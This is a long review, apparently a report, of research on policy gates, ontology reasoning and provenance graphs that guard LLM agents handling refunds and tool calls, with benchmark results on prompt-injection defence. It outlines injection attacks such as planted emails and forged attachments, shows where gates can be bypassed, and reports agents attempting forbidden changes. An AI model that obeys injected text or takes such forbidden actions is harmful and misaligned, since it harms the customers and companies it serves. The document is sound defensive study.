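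The benefit of a gate is especially clear in a task where the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates solved this task in all 16 runs, while agents without them solved it in at most one of 16, because the gate checked the booking instead of relying on what the customer said.

The GPT-5.2 result matters more for current systems, since GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, but it is also less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 20.8 points. The stronger model still attempted forbidden changes, and the gates rejected at least one call in 43 of its 250 runs. On three tasks where the gates rejected calls, the model did worse with them than without them.

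The gates varied widely in accuracy. Reddy and colleagues counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's solution also avoided the call. By that measure, all 161 of the cancellation gate's rejections were correct, compared with only 2 of the baggage gate's 42. If an airline deployed the baggage gate, most of the requests it refused would be legitimate. The researchers credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the improvement, but removing it in a test with five gates lowered success by only 2 points, which fits poorly with that claim.

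The gates made little difference where tools already enforce their own rules. On eight tasks from the retail part of τ²-bench, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with the gates. The drop could be due to chance, and the researchers mostly attribute it to a bug in a gate. On another benchmark, BFCL, a gate that checked whether calls matched the tools' definitions was never triggered. But the violations in the NOMOS test showed that the retail tools do not enforce the entire policy. For example, a tool cannot check whether the customer has given an explicit "yes", because the order data does not record it.

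Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates from the airline policy and tested them on a single set of tasks, so the gates might do less well on new tasks. They also didn't test whether forcefully repeating the same four rules in the prompt would have helped as much.

### A gate with a proof

Sankar and colleagues wrote their gate, LEANGUARD, in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Their policies have three kinds of rules, which the gate combines as follows:

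```
allow  if and only if  at least one permit holds
                  and  every applicable requirement holds
                  and  no applicable forbid holds
                  and  no rule caused an error
```

Unlike a Cedar rule, a LEANGUARD rule can refer to earlier events. It can require that something happened immediately before the proposed action, that it happened at some earlier point, or that a condition has held ever since a certain event. A customer's confirmation applies to one exact action and works only once. In the retailer's case, a manager's approval of an 800-euro payment to account A would not cover a payment to account B or a second payment to A.

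The researchers proved that, for every possible history of events, the program allows a call exactly when the formal policy does. The proof eliminates bugs in the code that evaluates the rules, but as with VeriGuard, people must still check that the formal policy matches the written one. A language model drafted the 45 rules for τ²-bench and people corrected them, so the program would enforce any mistake they missed.

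In τ²-bench, five Qwen models without a gate made at least 33 calls that broke the formal policy and changed data. With LEANGUARD as the gate, they made none, which follows from the design because the gate and the count use the same rules. A language model that judged the runs against the written policy gives a more independent, though less reliable, measure. It flagged 9.7% of runs without the gate and 6.5% with it. Some of the remaining flags were the judge's errors, and others concerned requirements that the formal rules left out.

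The gate had little effect on how many tasks agents completed. They completed 72.7% of tasks without the gate and 70.9% when its denials included a reason, a difference that could be due to chance. When denials included no reason, agents completed 68.9%, a statistically significant drop.

LEANGUARD reduced completion of ordinary tasks far more on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The researchers gave the agents no permission to change anything, and completion fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The success rate of direct prompt injection, in which the attacker's text is in the request itself, fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. For injections hidden in other data, it fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. In the telecom part, where ordinary tasks rarely require changes, completion stayed at about 75% and the success rate of direct injection fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. These results suggest that a gate can stop attacks with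 little loss of ordinary work when the agent needs few permissions. They are weaker evidence for agents that have to make changes, such as issuing refunds.

### A solver and a model that fills in the facts

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, used formal methods to check the rules themselves. Their system describes each situation with a fixed set of fields, such as whether a tool is on the task's permitted list. A language model proposes rules over these fields. Before deployment, a program called Z3 searches all possible combinations of field values for one in which the rules would allow something that the safety requirements forbid. If Z3 finds one, the model revises the rules. If it finds none, the rules have no such gap within the fields and requirements that people defined.

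While the agent runs, ordinary code applies the finished rules. A language model still fills in some of the fields, including where an argument came from, so a wrong value can lead to a wrong decision, as in VeriGuard. The results below give each figure first without ActGov, then with it. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark in which agents must often follow legitimate instructions from outside content.

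| Model | AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-flash | 85.7% → 71.4% | 6.9% → 0% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 4.6% → 0.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 85.7% → 73.5% | 3.1% → 0% | 65.0% → 61.7% | 3.6% → 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 87.8% → 75.5% | 6.1% → 0% | 76.7% → 60.0% | 8.6% → 0.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.3% → 61.2% | 3.6% → 0% | 46.7% → 43.3% | 11.1% → 0.7% |

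ActGov stopped nearly all the attacks, but few had succeeded without it, and it often caused agents to fail more than a tenth of their ordinary tasks. With Progent, a rival system that limits an agent's permissions, DeepSeek completed more AgentDojo tasks (81.6%) than with ActGov, and 0.8% of attacks succeeded. On AgentDyn, DeepSeek completed only 21.7% of tasks with Progent.

ActGov also depends heavily on its rules having been built from similar tasks. Zhang and colleagues built the rules from half of each benchmark's attack cases and tested them on the other half, with human review during the process. When they applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but DeepSeek completed only 10% of its ordinary tasks. When they applied the AgentDyn rules to AgentDojo, it completed 22.4%. A company that gives its agent new tools or duties should expect to revise the rules first.

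### After a denial

A gate can prevent a wrong action, but the agent still has to find a correct one. In one airline task that Reddy and colleagues tested, the same gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five runs.

Sankar and colleagues compared how often agents recovered from two kinds of denial. In one, the agent learned only that the call had not run. In the other, it also received the broken rule and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". Agents met the missing requirement and then carried out the action in 34 of 620 cases (5.5%) without the explanation and 48 of 526 (9.1%) with it. Both rates are low partly because many denied actions should never happen, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. The explanation also reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents repeated themselves less.

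These results make the airline experiment harder to interpret, because its gates always returned a reason. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from the message rather than the block.

Software can sometimes find the correction without the model. For each of 252 denials caused by a wrong argument, Sankar and colleagues searched for a small change that the policy would allow. They found one for 88, each with a proof, in a median of 2 milliseconds. In 64 of the 88, the change was to send a refund to the order's original payment method. The retailer's agent should propose the same change after its attempt to pay account B. The search ran on recorded denials, so no agent has yet worked with these corrections. A retailer may prefer to offer the correction rather than apply it automatically, since a customer who has closed account A would not want the money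 sent there.

### When the guarantee holds

A gate guarantees that the agent cannot carry out a forbidden action, whatever an email or a customer has told it, if the rule is correct, the gate fails closed, and three other conditions hold.

Every route to the action has to pass through the gate. AWS's engine, for example, covers only calls that go through its gateway. General-purpose tools are a particular problem because a single shell command can do almost anything, so LEANGUARD blocks such commands. Some attacks do harm through the agent's reply, without needing a tool call. In the customer-service and travel parts of DTap, these attacks still succeeded in 30.2% of runs with LEANGUARD, compared with 41.0% without it.

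The gate also relies on correct state and confirmations. A false `paidFrom` link in the graph would defeat the account rule. In the τ²-bench test, a language model stood in for the screen on which customers confirm an action, and it sometimes recorded confirmations incorrectly. The proof did not cover that step.

Finally, the gate must be able to check the rule using the data it can read. The delivery rule needs a date and the account rule needs the paying account, and the retailer has both. A limit per order would also need the earlier refunds on that order. An employee must still judge vague conditions, such as whether an excuse is "reasonable".

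## Using an ontology to decide whether an action's preconditions hold

A rule written for `issue_refund` does not apply when the agent calls `issue_store_credit`. The retailer needs a second rule for store credit, a third for the payment provider's `reverse_charge` tool, and another each time it buys software that can return money to customers. With an ontology, it can write the rule once for a class of actions and state which tools perform them. The ontology can also list what must be true before an action, so software can tell a refund that breaks the rules from one that is only waiting for a manager's approval.

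### One rule for several tools

Part of the retailer's ontology might look like this:

```
issue_refund         performs      RefundAction
reverse_charge       performs      RefundAction
issue_store_credit   performs      StoreCreditAction
RefundAction         subclass of   CompensationAction
StoreCreditAction    subclass of   CompensationAction
```

If the retailer attaches the approval rule to `CompensationAction`, all three tools inherit it. The account rule belongs to `RefundAction`, because store credit doesn't go to a bank account. A new tool then needs one new line instead of a new set of rules, but that line can be wrong. If an employee files `issue_store_credit` under customer messages because it emails a voucher code, the approval rule never applies to it. A programmer could get much of the same benefit by calling one checking function from three gates, which is probably the better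 choice for a company with three tools.

A company can also use an ontology to restrict what an agent can request. *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, OaK, which combines definitions with a set of functions, freezes both after training, and gives the agent no other route to the data. With DeepSeek-v4-flash, 55.9% of OaK's travel plans met every requirement, compared with 15.3% for a standard agent and 51.5% for the best rival method. The tests included no attacks. Freezing the functions also doesn't ensure that a permitted call is right at a given moment. If OaK had a refund function that didn't check for approval, an agent could refund 800 euros without approval.

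### Database queries that nobody can list in advance

Assigning tools to classes works less well when one tool can do many things. A database agent may have a single tool, `run_query`, and write a new query for every question. *ARGOS* (Pathirage, Seneviratne and McGuinness, 2025) proposes an ontology design pattern, a reusable template for building ontologies, to control such queries.

The first part of the pattern describes the database's tables and columns, the second states what each agent may do with them, and the third represents the query. Before a query runs, software splits it into clauses and links each column name to the matching column in the database description. A reasoner then applies seven rules and marks every use of a table or column that violates a policy.

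ARGOS distinguishes viewing data from processing it. Suppose the retailer lets its agent use account numbers to match payments but not display them:

```
SELECT orderId FROM orders WHERE paidFrom = 'accountA'
      → allowed: the query only filters on paidFrom

SELECT orderId, paidFrom FROM orders WHERE amount > 500
      → violation: the query displays paidFrom
```

The reasoner marks one column in one place in the query, so the agent can learn which part to remove. Ordinary database permissions usually cover a whole table or column, regardless of how a query uses it.

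The distinction between filtering on a column and viewing it is useful, but it does not fully protect the data. An agent that may filter on `paidFrom` can discover an account number by trying values until a query returns an order. The published rule against viewing a column also applies only when the column is not inside a function, presumably so that agents can report totals, but `MAX(paidFrom)` for a single order would return the account number. A rule also takes effect only if the reasoner can establish all of its conditions, so if the software fails to link a name to its column, the reasoner finds no violation.

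Pathirage and colleagues wrote 25 questions to test whether the pattern could represent a database, express policies and detect violations, and it handled all 25. This shows that the pattern can express the rules they had in mind, but they did not test it with a working agent or with queries designed to get around it.

### From a tool call to a verdict

SecureGARD, a system by Xiong and colleagues, applies ontology reasoning to actions such as sending an email or making a payment. It first translates each proposed tool call into a general action, a step called grounding. The result contains the action's class and effects, the role of each argument, and context such as where the arguments came from. The call `issue_refund(order=1042, amount=800, account=A)` would become a refund with an order, an amount and a receiving account.

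The ontology connects each class of action to conditions, or states, through four relations:

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `requires` | The state must hold before the action | A large refund requires a manager's approval |
| `establishes` | The action makes the state true if it succeeds | A refund closes the order to further refunds |
| `invalidates` | The action ends the state if it succeeds | A large refund uses up its approval |
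| `observes` | The action can reveal whether the state holds | An order lookup reveals which account paid |

These relations cannot express a condition such as "above 500 euros". The retailer would have to define large refunds as a separate class, and the grounding step would have to compare the amount with the limit.

SecureGARD first checks the action against a fixed boundary, which depends on the user's request, the capabilities of the tools and the origin of the arguments. One rule of the boundary forbids any change that does not serve the user's original goal or an accepted revision of the plan. If the action stays inside the boundary, the software works out which required states it has not yet verified:

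```
missing = required states − verified states

forbidden   if the action crosses the boundary
waiting     if it stays inside and something is missing
ready       if it stays inside and nothing is missing
```

Suppose the agent has looked up order 1042 and now proposes the 800-euro refund to account A, but no manager has approved it:

```
required = { delivered within 30 days, account A paid, manager approved }
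verified = { delivered within 30 days, account A paid }
missing  = { manager approved }
verdict  = waiting
```

The subtraction treats anything unverified as missing. *OA-RAG* (2026), which uses ontologies to answer questions, keeps OWL's open-world assumption. That assumption suits question answering, but it would be dangerous to apply it to a missing approval. In SecureGARD, an OWL axiom (a formal statement in the ontology) only sets the requirement, and the software that holds the call enforces it. This gives the axiom a narrower role than a conference slide described in Latent Space's *Ontologies Are So Back*, which read "an OWL axiom is a rule a machine enforces".

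Once SecureGARD has grounded a call, the verdict is deterministic, so the same grounding mistake produces the same wrong verdict every time. Xiong and colleagues do not report how often these mistakes occurred.

### From waiting to ready

When an action has to wait, SecureGARD stores the call with the missing requirement. The agent can then propose a step to meet that requirement, such as asking a manager, and this step goes through the same checks. If the step succeeds, SecureGARD evaluates the stored call again instead of releasing it automatically.

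After each successful action, the software updates its list of verified facts:

```
new facts = (old facts − facts the action invalidates)
            + facts the action establishes
            + facts verified in the action's result
```

If the approval system returns a record showing that Claire Martin approved the refund, the software adds her approval to the list of verified facts. Every precondition now holds, so the refund is ready. Once the payment has gone through, the software deletes the approval from the list, so a second large refund would need a new one. If the agent checks for an approval and finds none, the list stays the same.

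The agent's own claims and the free text of an email cannot add facts to the list. In an example from the paper, a user asks an agent to send `payroll.pdf` to Dora. A planted email gives the attacker's address as hers and claims that someone has already verified it. The software holds the call because no verified fact connects Dora with that address. A contact lookup then returns her real address, and the software forbids the call. It could likewise hold a refund to account B until the order lookup showed that account A had paid, and then forbid the refund.

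*OntoAct* (2026) presents an agent that treats uncertainty in a similar way. It treats a missing reading as unknown. An action that depends on an explanation needs a confirmed hypothesis whose conditions still hold, but an observation does not. For example, a retailer's agent built this way could track a parcel without a confirmed hypothesis, but it could not refund a customer for a lost parcel until the loss was confirmed.

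### How the ontology gains new rules

Writing every requirement by hand would be slow, so Xiong and colleagues used a language model to suggest some of them before deployment. They split AgentDojo's user tasks into 40% for training, 10% for validation and 50% for testing. Software collected the training runs that exposed a gap in the ontology and discarded failures caused by bad planning, broken tools or unreliable data. The researchers then used GPT-4o to propose axioms, such as "sending an email requires a verified recipient", from short summaries of the remaining cases.

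The proposals could use only the four relations and a fixed vocabulary. A new `requires` axiom needed evidence both from cases where the action failed or had to wait while the state was missing and from cases where it went ahead once the state was present. Repeated runs of the same task counted as one piece of evidence.

Each proposal then had to pass four tests:

- it corrects the failures that prompted it;
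- the ontology remains free of contradictions, according to an OWL reasoner called HermiT;
- certain protected conclusions still follow from the ontology;
- the proposal does not conflict with the validation cases.

If several changes passed, the software chose the smallest. The process added 24 axioms before the researchers froze the ontology.

The consistency test is the easiest of these tests to overrate. A rule that every refund requires the customer's date of birth would pass because it doesn't contradict anything in the retailer's ontology, but it would delay every refund for no good reason. The validation cases might expose such a rule if they included enough refunds. Xiong and colleagues checked the protected conclusions with only six tests.

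The method is also better suited to technical dependencies than to company policy. If a payment tool pays an unapproved 800-euro refund without an error, the training runs contain no failure from which to learn the approval rule, so the retailer would still have to write that rule.

### Results on three benchmarks

Xiong and colleagues tested the frozen ontology on AgentDojo and then on two other benchmarks. They used only the prompt injection attacks from *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024), which covers many kinds of attack on agents. AgentDyn, by Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), has 60 longer tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life.

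The evaluation compared SecureGARD with four other defences. Tool Filter hides tools that seem irrelevant to the request, Progent limits the agent's permissions, DRIFT checks the agent's steps against a plan and isolates injected text, and CaMeL tracks where data came from. Each cell below gives the percentages of tasks completed without an attack, tasks completed under attack, and attacks that succeeded.

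| Model and benchmark | No defence | Tool Filter | Progent | DRIFT | CaMeL | SecureGARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, AgentDojo | 67.4 / 37.3 / 27.3 | 59.5 / 41.0 / 9.0 | 45.3 / 33.3 / 10.3 | 57.3 / 50.3 / 2.3 | 30.3 / 33.6 / 0.7 | 58.8 / 61.6 / 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, ASB | 51.7 / 37.7 / 49.1 | no result | 25.5 / 28.5 / 15.8 | 26.5 / 28.5 / 4.7 | no result | 34.8 / 32.5 / 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, AgentDyn | 46.7 / 35.7 / 50.0 | 6.7 / 4.8 / 6.2 | 6.7 / 3.8 / 10.3 | 18.3 / 20.3 / 3.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 22.5 / 0.0 |
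| Qwen3.8-Flash, AgentDojo | 87.3 / 69.9 / 2.8 | 53.1 / 49.5 / 0.8 | 67.3 / 68.8 / 2.5 | 65.7 / 64.5 / 0.4 | 29.1 / 30.8 / 0.0 | 61.4 / 69.8 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, ASB | 23.7 / 14.8 / 10.5 | no result | 20.0 / 12.0 / 0.5 | 29.3 / 16.5 / 2.3 | no result | 35.3 / 22.3 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, AgentDyn | 73.3 / 69.6 / 2.2 | 0.0 / 0.2 / 0.0 | 15.0 / 17.9 / 0.2 | 11.7 / 15.5 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 26.7 / 21.2 / 0.0 |

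No attack succeeded against SecureGARD in any of the six settings, or in three further rounds on AgentDojo with different random seeds. With GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo, the agent completed far more tasks under attack with SecureGARD than without a defence. On ASB with Qwen3.8-Flash, SecureGARD used about as many tokens and took about as long as the undefended agent.

The defence reduced ordinary task completion by widely varying amounts. Without an attack, GPT-4o mini's success rate on AgentDojo fell from 67.4% to 58.8%. On AgentDyn, Qwen3.8-Flash's fell from 73.3% to 26.7%, or from 44 of 60 tasks to 16. Only 2.2% of attacks on AgentDyn had succeeded against the undefended agent, so a company would give up nearly two thirds of the completed work to remove a fairly small risk. That might be worthwhile for an agent that makes payments, but hardly for one that sorts email.

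Li and colleagues designed AgentDyn to expose this kind of loss. They found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it reads, so a defence can score well there by ignoring outside instructions. Every AgentDyn task contains at least one helpful outside instruction. For example, a bank may ask the agent to confirm a payment above 500 dollars with a code it has just emailed. SecureGARD's rule against changes outside the user's goal could easily block such steps, although Xiong and colleagues do not analyse which tasks failed or why.

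### How far to trust the comparison

No attack succeeded in the 477 attacked AgentDojo runs, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.6% for the same kinds of attack. The extra rounds brought the total to 1,908 runs but repeated the same 477 cases. Xiong and colleagues state that observing no successful attacks is not an absolute guarantee. They used the benchmarks' standard attacks and report no test with attacks aimed at SecureGARD.

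Standard attacks have also become a weaker test. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, but on AgentDyn the standard attack succeeded less than 1% of the time against undefended GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li and colleagues think newer models were probably trained on such attack texts. When they wrote attacks to suit each scenario, the success rates rose to 2.1% and 3.0%.

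Xiong and colleagues' results without attacks cover all 97 AgentDojo tasks, so they appear to include tasks that helped to build the ontology. The 477 attacked runs look more like a proper test set. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations of user task and attack in AgentDojo, about twice as many as were run. Different sets of tasks could also explain why SecureGARD's agents completed more AgentDojo tasks under attack than without an attack.

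Some of the rival results may not come from new runs. For GPT-4o mini on AgentDyn, 13 of the 15 figures for the undefended agent and the other defences match those that Li and colleagues published, after rounding. Xiong and colleagues say that all methods used identical settings, but the match suggests that they copied these figures. In this comparison, SecureGARD completed 12 ordinary tasks and DRIFT completed 11, so even a small difference in set-up could reverse SecureGARD's lead.

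### How much the ontology contributed

SecureGARD contains more than an ontology. Before the agent reads a tool's result, another component edits suspicious parts of it and leaves the other fields intact. Xiong and colleagues traced what happened in the 477 attacked AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o mini:

| Event | Runs |
|---|---|
| SecureGARD changed outside content before the agent read it | 421 |
| The agent proposed an action that matched the attacker's goal | 38 |
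| SecureGARD rejected or deferred such an action | 13 |
| Such an action ran | 26 |
| The attack succeeded | 0 |

Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 27.3% of cases, or about 130 runs. With SecureGARD, the agent proposed an action that matched the attacker's goal in 38 runs. Most attacks therefore failed before there was anything to check against the ontology, and the most likely reason is that SecureGARD edits outside content.

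The ontology and the boundary then let through more of these actions than they stopped or delayed. A run can appear in more than one row, but in 26 of the 38 runs at least one action that matched the attacker's goal reached its tool. None achieved the goal, and Xiong and colleagues do not explain why. An attack with several steps might fail because the agent completed only the first, such as opening a file but never sending it. A company would still want to know about those 26 runs, since even an incomplete attack may expose or change something.

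The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the reasoning about states, the attack success rate rose from zero to 0.21% (one run out of 477). Without the rule that every change must serve the user's goal, it rose to 1.7% (eight runs). That rule is in the ontology, but SecureGARD also enforces it separately at runtime, so ordinary code might achieve much the same result. The researchers did not test the system without its editing of outside content, although that effect would have been the most useful to measure.

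The ontology's larger effect was on task completion. Without state reasoning, the agent's completion rate under attack fell by 10.7 points. When the researchers disabled recovery from a waiting verdict, the rate fell by 8.3 points without an attack and 9.8 points with one, while the attack success rate stayed at zero. A refund that is waiting for a manager's approval can still go ahead, but an agent may give up if the refund is rejected.

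Removing the translation of tool calls into general actions caused the largest loss, 34.1 points when there was no attack. This is weaker evidence for an ontology than it seems, because SecureGARD's other parts expect those general actions as input. A fairer test would replace the ontology with separate rules for each tool and keep everything else the same, but Xiong and colleagues did not run one.

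ASB provides the best evidence that the ontology improved security. With GPT-4o mini, attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence, 4.3% with SecureGARD's initial ontology, and 0% after the process had added the 24 axioms. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 36.5% to 34.8% with the additions. The axioms came entirely from AgentDojo, so some of their benefit carried over to unfamiliar tools. But most of the reduction in attacks came from the rest of the system, including the initial ontology.

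### Limits for a company

Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that SecureGARD depends on the detail of its initial axioms and the number of situations its training runs cover. Its four relations cannot yet express richer rules about time, conditions or combinations of actions. For example, the retailer's policy contains a time limit and an amount limit, and a limit on the total refunded per order would combine several actions. Other software could check these limits and supply the results as verified facts, as with the delivery date in the refund example, but the code for each check would have to be maintained outside the ontology.

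The researchers also say they have not explored longer tasks or rapidly changing tools in much depth, and companies would probably meet both. SecureGARD comes from university researchers, who have less commercial interest in the result than many of the vendors that test their own controls. But they report no deployment in a company, and neither do Pathirage and colleagues for ARGOS. It is therefore unknown how often valid requests would get stuck at "waiting" at a real refund desk, or how much work it would take staff to keep the classes and requirements up to date.

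## Recording an agent run as a provenance graph

Gates and precondition checks act before a payment. Afterwards, the retailer may have to find out which data led the agent to pay a particular account and which other payments relied on the same data. A provenance graph stores the links needed to answer both questions.

### The PROV model and the refund run

The W3C published PROV in 2013, and the model has three core classes. An entity is a thing with some content, such as an email or a payment record. An activity is something that happens over a period of time, such as a model call. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears responsibility for an activity, so in PROV the manager Claire Martin is an agent just as much as the refund software is. Five relations connect the classes:

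| Relation | Connects | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `used` | activity to entity | The activity took this data as input |
| `wasGeneratedBy` | entity to activity | The activity produced this data |
| `wasInformedBy` | activity to activity | One activity used something that the other produced |
| `wasAttributedTo` | entity to agent | This agent is responsible for the data |
| `wasAssociatedWith` | activity to agent | This agent is responsible for the activity |

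Suppose the retailer had not yet installed its gate, and the agent paid the 800 euros to account B. A small graph of the run might look like this:

```
payment       wasGeneratedBy      refundCall
refundCall    used                arguments     (order 1042, 800, account B)
arguments     wasGeneratedBy      modelCall
modelCall     used                email
modelCall     used                orderRecord
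refundCall    wasInformedBy       modelCall
arguments     wasAttributedTo     refundAgent
refundCall    wasAssociatedWith   refundAgent
```

Each link between data and steps points back in time, so an investigator can start at the payment and follow the links to the refund call, its arguments, the model call, and then the email and the order record. The `wasInformedBy` link connects the refund call directly to the model call, which helps when nobody stored the data that passed between them.

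The graph shows that the model read both the email and the order record, but not which of them account B came from. A person can find out by opening both. For software to find out, the graph would need a separate entity for each argument and a link from "account B" to the email. Because the value passed through the model, the application can't observe that link and has to infer it, for example by searching the email for the account number. This works well for account numbers but poorly for information that the model has summarised or reworded.

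### The classes that PROV-AGENT adds

PROV has no special classes for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them, borrowing some concepts from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data.

| Class | Type in PROV | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| `AIAgent` | agent | The refund agent |
| `AgentTool` | activity | One run of `issue_refund` |
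| `AIModelInvocation` | activity | One call to the language model |
| `Prompt` | entity | The text sent to the model, including the email |
| `ResponseData` | entity | The model's answer, with the proposed call |
| `AIModel` | entity | The model's name, provider and settings |

Some agent software already stores prompts and responses, but usually separately from the records of the surrounding work. PROV-AGENT also has classes for ordinary tasks and their data, so one graph can contain the model's answer, the payment and the entry in the retailer's accounts.

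To record a tool, a developer adds a decorator, which is a line of code above a function that changes what happens when the function runs. This one saves the function's inputs and outputs and links them to the agent. For model calls, the developer puts a wrapper around the object through which the program contacts the model. The wrapper saves the prompt, the response, the model's details and, optionally, the response time. Adapted to the retailer, the code would look roughly like this:

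```
@flowcept_agent_tool
def assess_refund(order, email):
    llm = FlowceptLLM(existing_model)
    prompt = write_prompt(order, email)
    return llm.invoke(prompt)
```

Flowcept, an open-source system, stores the records. In both this example and the one from Souza and colleagues, the model call takes place inside the tool, and Flowcept connects the two with `wasInformedBy`. But in the retailer's refund agent, the model finishes its answer before the application runs `issue_refund`, so the developers would probably have to pass an identifier from the model call to the refund function to get the same link.

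The first version of the software records only the agent's identifier and name. If a developer changed the code of `issue_refund` on Tuesday, the graph would not show which version made a payment that day. PROV-AGENT can represent version details, but somebody would have to add code to collect them.

Souza and colleagues want the graph to answer four kinds of question. For the retailer, these would be:

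- **Which input data led to a decision?** The email and the order record that the model read before it proposed account B.
- **How did the decision affect what ran next?** The refund call ran, and no request went to a manager.
- **Which later results did an agent's step affect?** The payment, the entry in the accounts and the confirmation sent to the customer.
- **Where did wrong data come from, and where did it spread?** The email, and every other case in which an agent read it.

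The graph only partly answers the first question because it lists the model's inputs, some of which may not have affected its output.

### A demonstration in metal printing

Souza and colleagues tried the system on a planned process for printing metal parts at Oak Ridge. Sensors measure each layer as the printer adds it. A simulation predicts how several possible settings would affect the next layers, another program scores them, and an agent that calls GPT-4o picks one. The agent also sees its previous choices, so a mistake in layer 2 can carry through the rest of a part that may have thousands of layers.

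The researchers present five sample queries, which ran on a workflow that imitates the planned one. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. One query retrieves the prompt and response behind a surprising choice in layer 2, and another follows a faulty choice back to the sensor data and forward to the results it affected. The graph helps explain such choices, but each query starts from a decision that a person or another program has already noticed.

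The researchers call this a preliminary evaluation. It demonstrates that software can record agent steps and ordinary steps in one graph and retrieve the connections between them. The researchers did not test whether the graph helped people find errors faster or improved the printed parts.

### Logs, traces and provenance graphs

Many companies already collect traces with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. A trace describes one request as a tree of spans, and each span is a timed operation that usually has a parent operation. With invented times and a model called `model-x`, a trace of the refund might contain:

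```
invoke_agent refund_agent            4.1 s
    chat model-x                     1.2 s
    execute_tool look_up_order       0.1 s
    chat model-x                     1.9 s
    execute_tool issue_refund        0.6 s
```

An engineer can see at once that the model calls took most of the time. The tree also shows that all four steps belong to the same run, but it has no link showing that the second model call read the result of the order lookup.

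| | Ordinary log | OpenTelemetry trace | Provenance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Events and their times | Timed operations, their parents and details such as the model's name | Data, steps and responsible parties, with a named relation for each link |
| A question it suits | Did a refund go out at 10:42? | Which step failed or took too long? | Which data went into this refund? |
| A question that needs extra work | Which email belonged to this refund? | Which earlier result did the model read? | Did that result change the model's answer? |

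A trace may also lack the content that an investigator needs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* makes recording the system instructions and the messages sent to the model opt-in. Under the default settings, the retailer could see that a model call took place but not the line about account B. Companies have good reason to keep that default for many agents, since prompts can contain customers' private data.

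A company can use more than one format. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes the Oak Ridge system, in which a service receives records from different programs, converts them to a common PROV-based schema and saves them in a database. The retailer could add identifiers for the email and the order record to its OpenTelemetry spans and build the provenance links from those. Users of the Oak Ridge system can also ask questions in ordinary language, which a language model turns into database queries. A wrong query can return a plausible but wrong answer, as it can for the finance director's question about refunds in Lyon.

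### OpenTelemetry's unsettled names for agents

OpenTelemetry's conventions give each operation and detail a standard name, so that products from different vendors can read the same trace. The names for AI agents still have "Development" status and change often. Greptime (2026), which sells a database for this kind of record, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Version 1.39 added conventions for MCP, and version 1.41 required each tool span's name to include the tool's name.

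In June 2026 the project moved these conventions to their own repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. The article comes from TrueFoundry, a vendor with an interest in companies adopting the conventions, but it advises them not to treat the names as final.

Because of these changes, a query for `gen_ai.system` finds nothing in a trace that uses the newer name, and it may not produce an error. Two programs in the same company can also use different names, because OpenTelemetry says existing software should keep its current version of the conventions unless someone opts in to the newer one. A company that keeps traces for years should therefore store the version of the conventions with each trace.

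### Influence and support

Even a complete graph of the steps leaves open whether a payment was right. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of research on agent records, distinguish between what happened, what influenced the result and what supports it. Each needs a different kind of work to establish:

| Question | How to answer it | For the payment to account B |
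|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Read the recorded steps | The model read the email and the order record, and the application paid account B |
| What influenced the result? | Remove or change an input and run the case again | Without the line about account B, the agent pays account A |
| What supports the result? | Compare the evidence with what the action requires | The order record names account A, so it does not support the payment |

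PROV's `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` relations answer the first question. Wang and colleagues define nine relations, some taken from PROV and some more specific. `Depend-on`, for example, means that an input shaped a step, which is a stronger claim than `used`. Only `Support` and `Contradict` have no counterpart in PROV, because they compare the content of two items rather than describe how the items were produced.

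Suppose the customer's email has an attachment, a forged statement that account B paid for order 1042. The agent reads it and pays account B. The retailer then runs the case again on a test copy of its systems without the attachment, and this time the agent pays account A. The attachment caused the wrong payment but did not justify it:

```
refundCall     depends on     forgedStatement
orderRecord    contradicts    forgedStatement
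```

Wang and colleagues make the same point about an agent's memory, where a false item can cause an action while supporting nothing. But they establish support by reading the content of the two items. This would not be enough for the forged statement, because a reviewer who looked only at the attachment would find exactly the fact that the payment needs. The retailer should accept only its own payment system as evidence of which account paid, as with the `paidFrom` links in its knowledge graph.

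Influence is difficult to establish as well. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so one rerun with a different result proves little. The retailer would have to run each version several times. If both the email and the attachment name account B, removing one alone may not change the result, even though together they caused the payment. The tests also need a copy of the payment system, or they will send real money.

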